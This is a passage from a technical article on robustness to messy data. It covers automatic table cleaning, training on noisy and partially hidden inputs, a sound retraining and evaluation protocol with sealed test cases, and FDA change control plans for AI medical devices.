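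TabClean had the best F1 score of five systems on five of six tables. On the sixth, a hospital table, it scored 0.87 against 0.95 for the two best systems, probably because identifiers and addresses need outside evidence. Its precision was at least 0.99 on every table, but Wang and colleagues counted a false positive only when a program changed a cell that was already correct. If it replaced one wrong value with another, they counted a missed error. The high precision therefore means that TabClean rarely changed correct cells, though some of its corrections could still be wrong.

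The tax program also has a rule that strips leading zeros from postcodes, turning 00627 into 627, because the benchmark's clean version writes them that way. US postcodes have five digits, and those in New England and Puerto Rico begin with 0, so the rule would damage a real address list. A cleaning program repeats whatever convention people applied to the sample, so somebody who knows the data should read the code before using it.

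Automatic repair works much less well without a corrected sample. Fadlallah tested seven systems without a clean reference, and only one ever proposed the correct replacement for an injected error, with a success rate of 2.8%. The most cautious system made no repairs. Systems without a clean reference should flag suspect values for a person and leave the data unchanged.

An old program can also miss new faults. If a taxi company switches from miles to kilometres without renaming the column, a program written for the old data may accept every distance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a program over long periods requires checks for such changes.

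Cleaning records has practical advantages over retraining when the faults follow regular patterns. People can inspect the cleaning code, switch off a single rule, and keep using it when they replace the model. Retraining makes more sense for faults too varied for rules, such as spelling errors in free text.

### Training on noisy text

Developers usually prepare a model for noisy text by training it on a mix of noisy and clean examples. They can collect and label real noisy text, or damage copies of clean examples and keep the original answers. If the damage removes the fact that determines the answer, they have to change the answer to an abstention.

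In the Bangla study, Sijan and colleagues used real noise. They had 4,504 newspaper sentences for training and validation, and added 3,705 sentences from automatic television transcripts. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 after training on newspaper text alone and after mixed training:

| Model | Clean news | TV transcripts | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | 68.9 → 68.8 | 58.3 → 69.4 | 50.3 → 52.4 |
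| XLM-R Large | 70.6 → 71.2 | 56.9 → 69.3 | 61.4 → 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 → 65.6 | 59.5 → 65.4 | 53.7 → 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 65.0 | 55.2 → 66.4 | 54.6 → 61.6 |

The two encoder models, BanglaBERT and XLM-R, gained 11 and 12 points on transcripts without losing accuracy on clean text. But they gained only one or two points on typing errors, a kind of noise that was not in the training data.

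The two generative models improved by 5 and 7 points on text with typing errors, but they improved by about as much on clean text. They got better at the task in general, and typing errors still lowered their scores by about as much as before. Mixed training also nearly doubled the number of training sentences, so some of the improvement may come from having more examples. Adding 3,705 clean sentences instead would have shown how much the noise itself contributed.

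### Training with hidden fields

For records with fixed fields, developers can hide a different random selection of values on each pass through the training data. The model has to make its prediction from the rest, so it can't rely on one field always being present. CLL-TIM may have relied on the Binet stage in this way.

Random hiding also weakens any link between blanks and outcomes that the model could have learned, because the added blanks carry no information about the patient. This may reduce accuracy while doctors' habits stay the same, but it may help when those habits change.

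*MOMATUNE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method with language models that read numerical records as text. One of its datasets, MiniBooNE, contains particle-physics measurements with 50 fields per record, but only about 36 fit into the model's input. The researchers shuffled the fields before each pass, so a different selection fit each time and the rest were hidden.

They also tried a second method, which trains the model to represent a record in the same way whichever fields it sees:

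1. Make two incomplete versions of the same record.
2. Have the model turn each version into a list of numbers, its internal representation.
3. Measure how far apart the two representations are.
4. Adjust the model to bring them closer together, while it continues learning to predict the text of the records.

To test the results, Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's representations of 2,000 records with all the visible fields. They then applied it to 1,000 others, with and without half of those fields. These are the AUROCs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

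| Extra training | All visible fields | Half of them removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.936 | 0.694 |
| Fields in fixed order | 0.955 | 0.584 |
| Fixed order, plus agreement between two separate parts | 0.952 | 0.533 |
| Shuffled fields | 0.951 | 0.719 |
| Shuffled fields, plus agreement between overlapping selections | 0.953 | 0.758 |

Training in a fixed order improved the score on fuller records but made it much worse on half-records. A team that tested only on fuller records would have released the model that did worse on incomplete ones.

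Shuffling made a larger difference (0.584 to 0.719) than agreement training (0.719 to 0.758). But the shuffled version was trained on ten arrangements of each record per pass, compared with one for the fixed-order version, so part of the improvement from shuffling may come from more training. The gain from agreement training is well outside the margin of error for the test records, but Lyu and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the gain would vary between training runs.

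Agreement training did harm when the two versions of a record had no fields in common. If one version contains a patient's lactate and the other her blood pressure, the model can make its representations of the two agree by discarding information found in only one version, even if that information predicts the outcome. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for systems that must handle partial records, and only after testing how to divide the records. The method also takes three runs of the model per training step instead of one, and it didn't clearly improve results on fuller records.

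The final stage of their method, which tunes the model to predict one outcome, also makes it worse at filling in missing values. Averaged over eight datasets, the version with shuffling and agreement training filled in 44.5% of missing values to within 10% of the truth before this stage and 23.4% after it. Lyu and colleagues measured the 0.758 before this stage and don't report the corresponding figure after it.

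Even 0.758 is far below the 0.953 for fuller records, so training made up for only a small part of the missing information. The classifier was also not trained on any half-records, and including some might have narrowed the gap with less effort. A language model may also be the wrong choice for tables of numbers. XGBoost, a standard program for tabular data, reached 0.983 on this dataset using the complete raw values, compared with 0.968 for the fully trained language model.

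### How to retrain without fooling yourself

The easiest mistake is to train on the failed cases and then report that the model now passes them. A sound cycle keeps some of the cases back:

1. Split the diagnosed failures into a training part and a sealed part.
2. Retrain on the training part together with ordinary records, including clean ones and ones with harmless gaps.
3. Choose between versions using a separate set of cases.
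4. Run the old and new models on the clean test, the messy test and the sealed part.
5. Draw fresh cases from live records and run both models on those too.
6. Release the new model only if it meets limits set in advance, and keep the old one ready.

Suppose a team has 200 failures, sets aside 80 for testing, and retrains the model on the other 120. The retrained model passes 114 of the 120 training cases (95%) but only 48 of the 80 test cases (60%). The 60% is the better estimate of how it will handle similar new cases. It still overstates the improvement if answers vary from run to run, because some of the original failures happened by chance. If the old model passes 12 of the 80 test cases on a second attempt, retraining has gained 48 − 12 = 36 cases.

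The split has to keep related cases together. If records from the same patient or the same broken sensor are in both parts, the model can pass the sealed cases by memorising related records from training. If the team uses artificial errors, it should also seal at least one kind of fault and some real errors. Otherwise a model that has only learned the patterns produced by the error-generating program will look robust.

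Using the sealed part to choose the best of many versions spoils it too. If ten versions would each be right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 77% on 100 cases by luck alone. This is why step 3 needs its own cases. Wang and colleagues likewise chose TabClean's programs on the corrected sample and measured their quality on other rows.

Retraining can also break cases that used to work, which software engineers call regressions. Suppose the old model is right on 920 of 1,000 clean records and the new one on 925. The new model may have fixed 30 cases and broken 25 others. The team should first check how many answers change between two runs of the old model, then read the 25 broken cases. If the new model abstains on most of them because of a harmless blank, its training examples probably contained too many unanswerable questions.

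Cleaning programs can also get worse from one version to the next. When Wang and colleagues used the latest version of each program instead of the best one, the average F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.85. On flight data, it fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

A small loss on clean records can outweigh a large gain on messy ones, depending on which records the system handles. In the earlier cost example, the system made errors on 3% of complete records and 20% of incomplete ones. Suppose retraining changes this to 4% and 14%, with everything else the same:

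| Policy | Cost per case, old model | Cost per case, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Send incomplete records to people | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Retraining helps an organisation that automates every record. If an organisation already sends incomplete records to people, retraining only adds errors on complete records. The retrained model's 14% error rate on incomplete records is also still above the 8% limit for automating them, so this organisation is better off keeping the old model and the gate.

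Sealed cases become less useful over time because developers learn what is in them and live records change. If a team adds 50 newly labelled live cases a month to a 300-case test and retires the oldest 50, it replaces the whole test in six months. The retired cases can go into training. Because scores from different months come from different cases, the team should always compare the old and new models on the same current set.

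### How the FDA handles planned updates

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device's software generally requires a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get planned changes authorised in advance, as part of the application for the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain:

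- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that manufacturers can make the changes covered by an authorised plan without submitting a new application for each one.

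A manufacturer could write tests on messy records into its protocol. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow retraining on new data from the same inputs if the new version catches at least 60% of cases among patients with a blood count and 50% among those without. The manufacturer could put a version that passes both tests into use once it has documented the change. If a version caught 65% of cases in the first group but only 40% in the second, it would fail the second test and could not go into use, even if its overall result had improved.

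The manufacturer can decide not to release the failed version, and the FDA doesn't regard that as a departure from the plan. Releasing it anyway would probably require a new application. Significant changes outside the plan generally make a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction. These legal provisions are binding, although the guidance is not.

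The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. A hospital that receives an update should rerun its own test on messy records, because its records may have different gaps from the manufacturer's.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this scheme, because a system can change without anyone retraining it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists changes to prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and the underlying model. Another company may supply that model and update it on its own schedule. According to The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may therefore need to monitor the underlying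 model as well as their own product.

The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements, and comments closed on 19 October 2026. Mondaq reports that one idea in it is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. More of the evidence that a device is safe would then come from new cases in live records.
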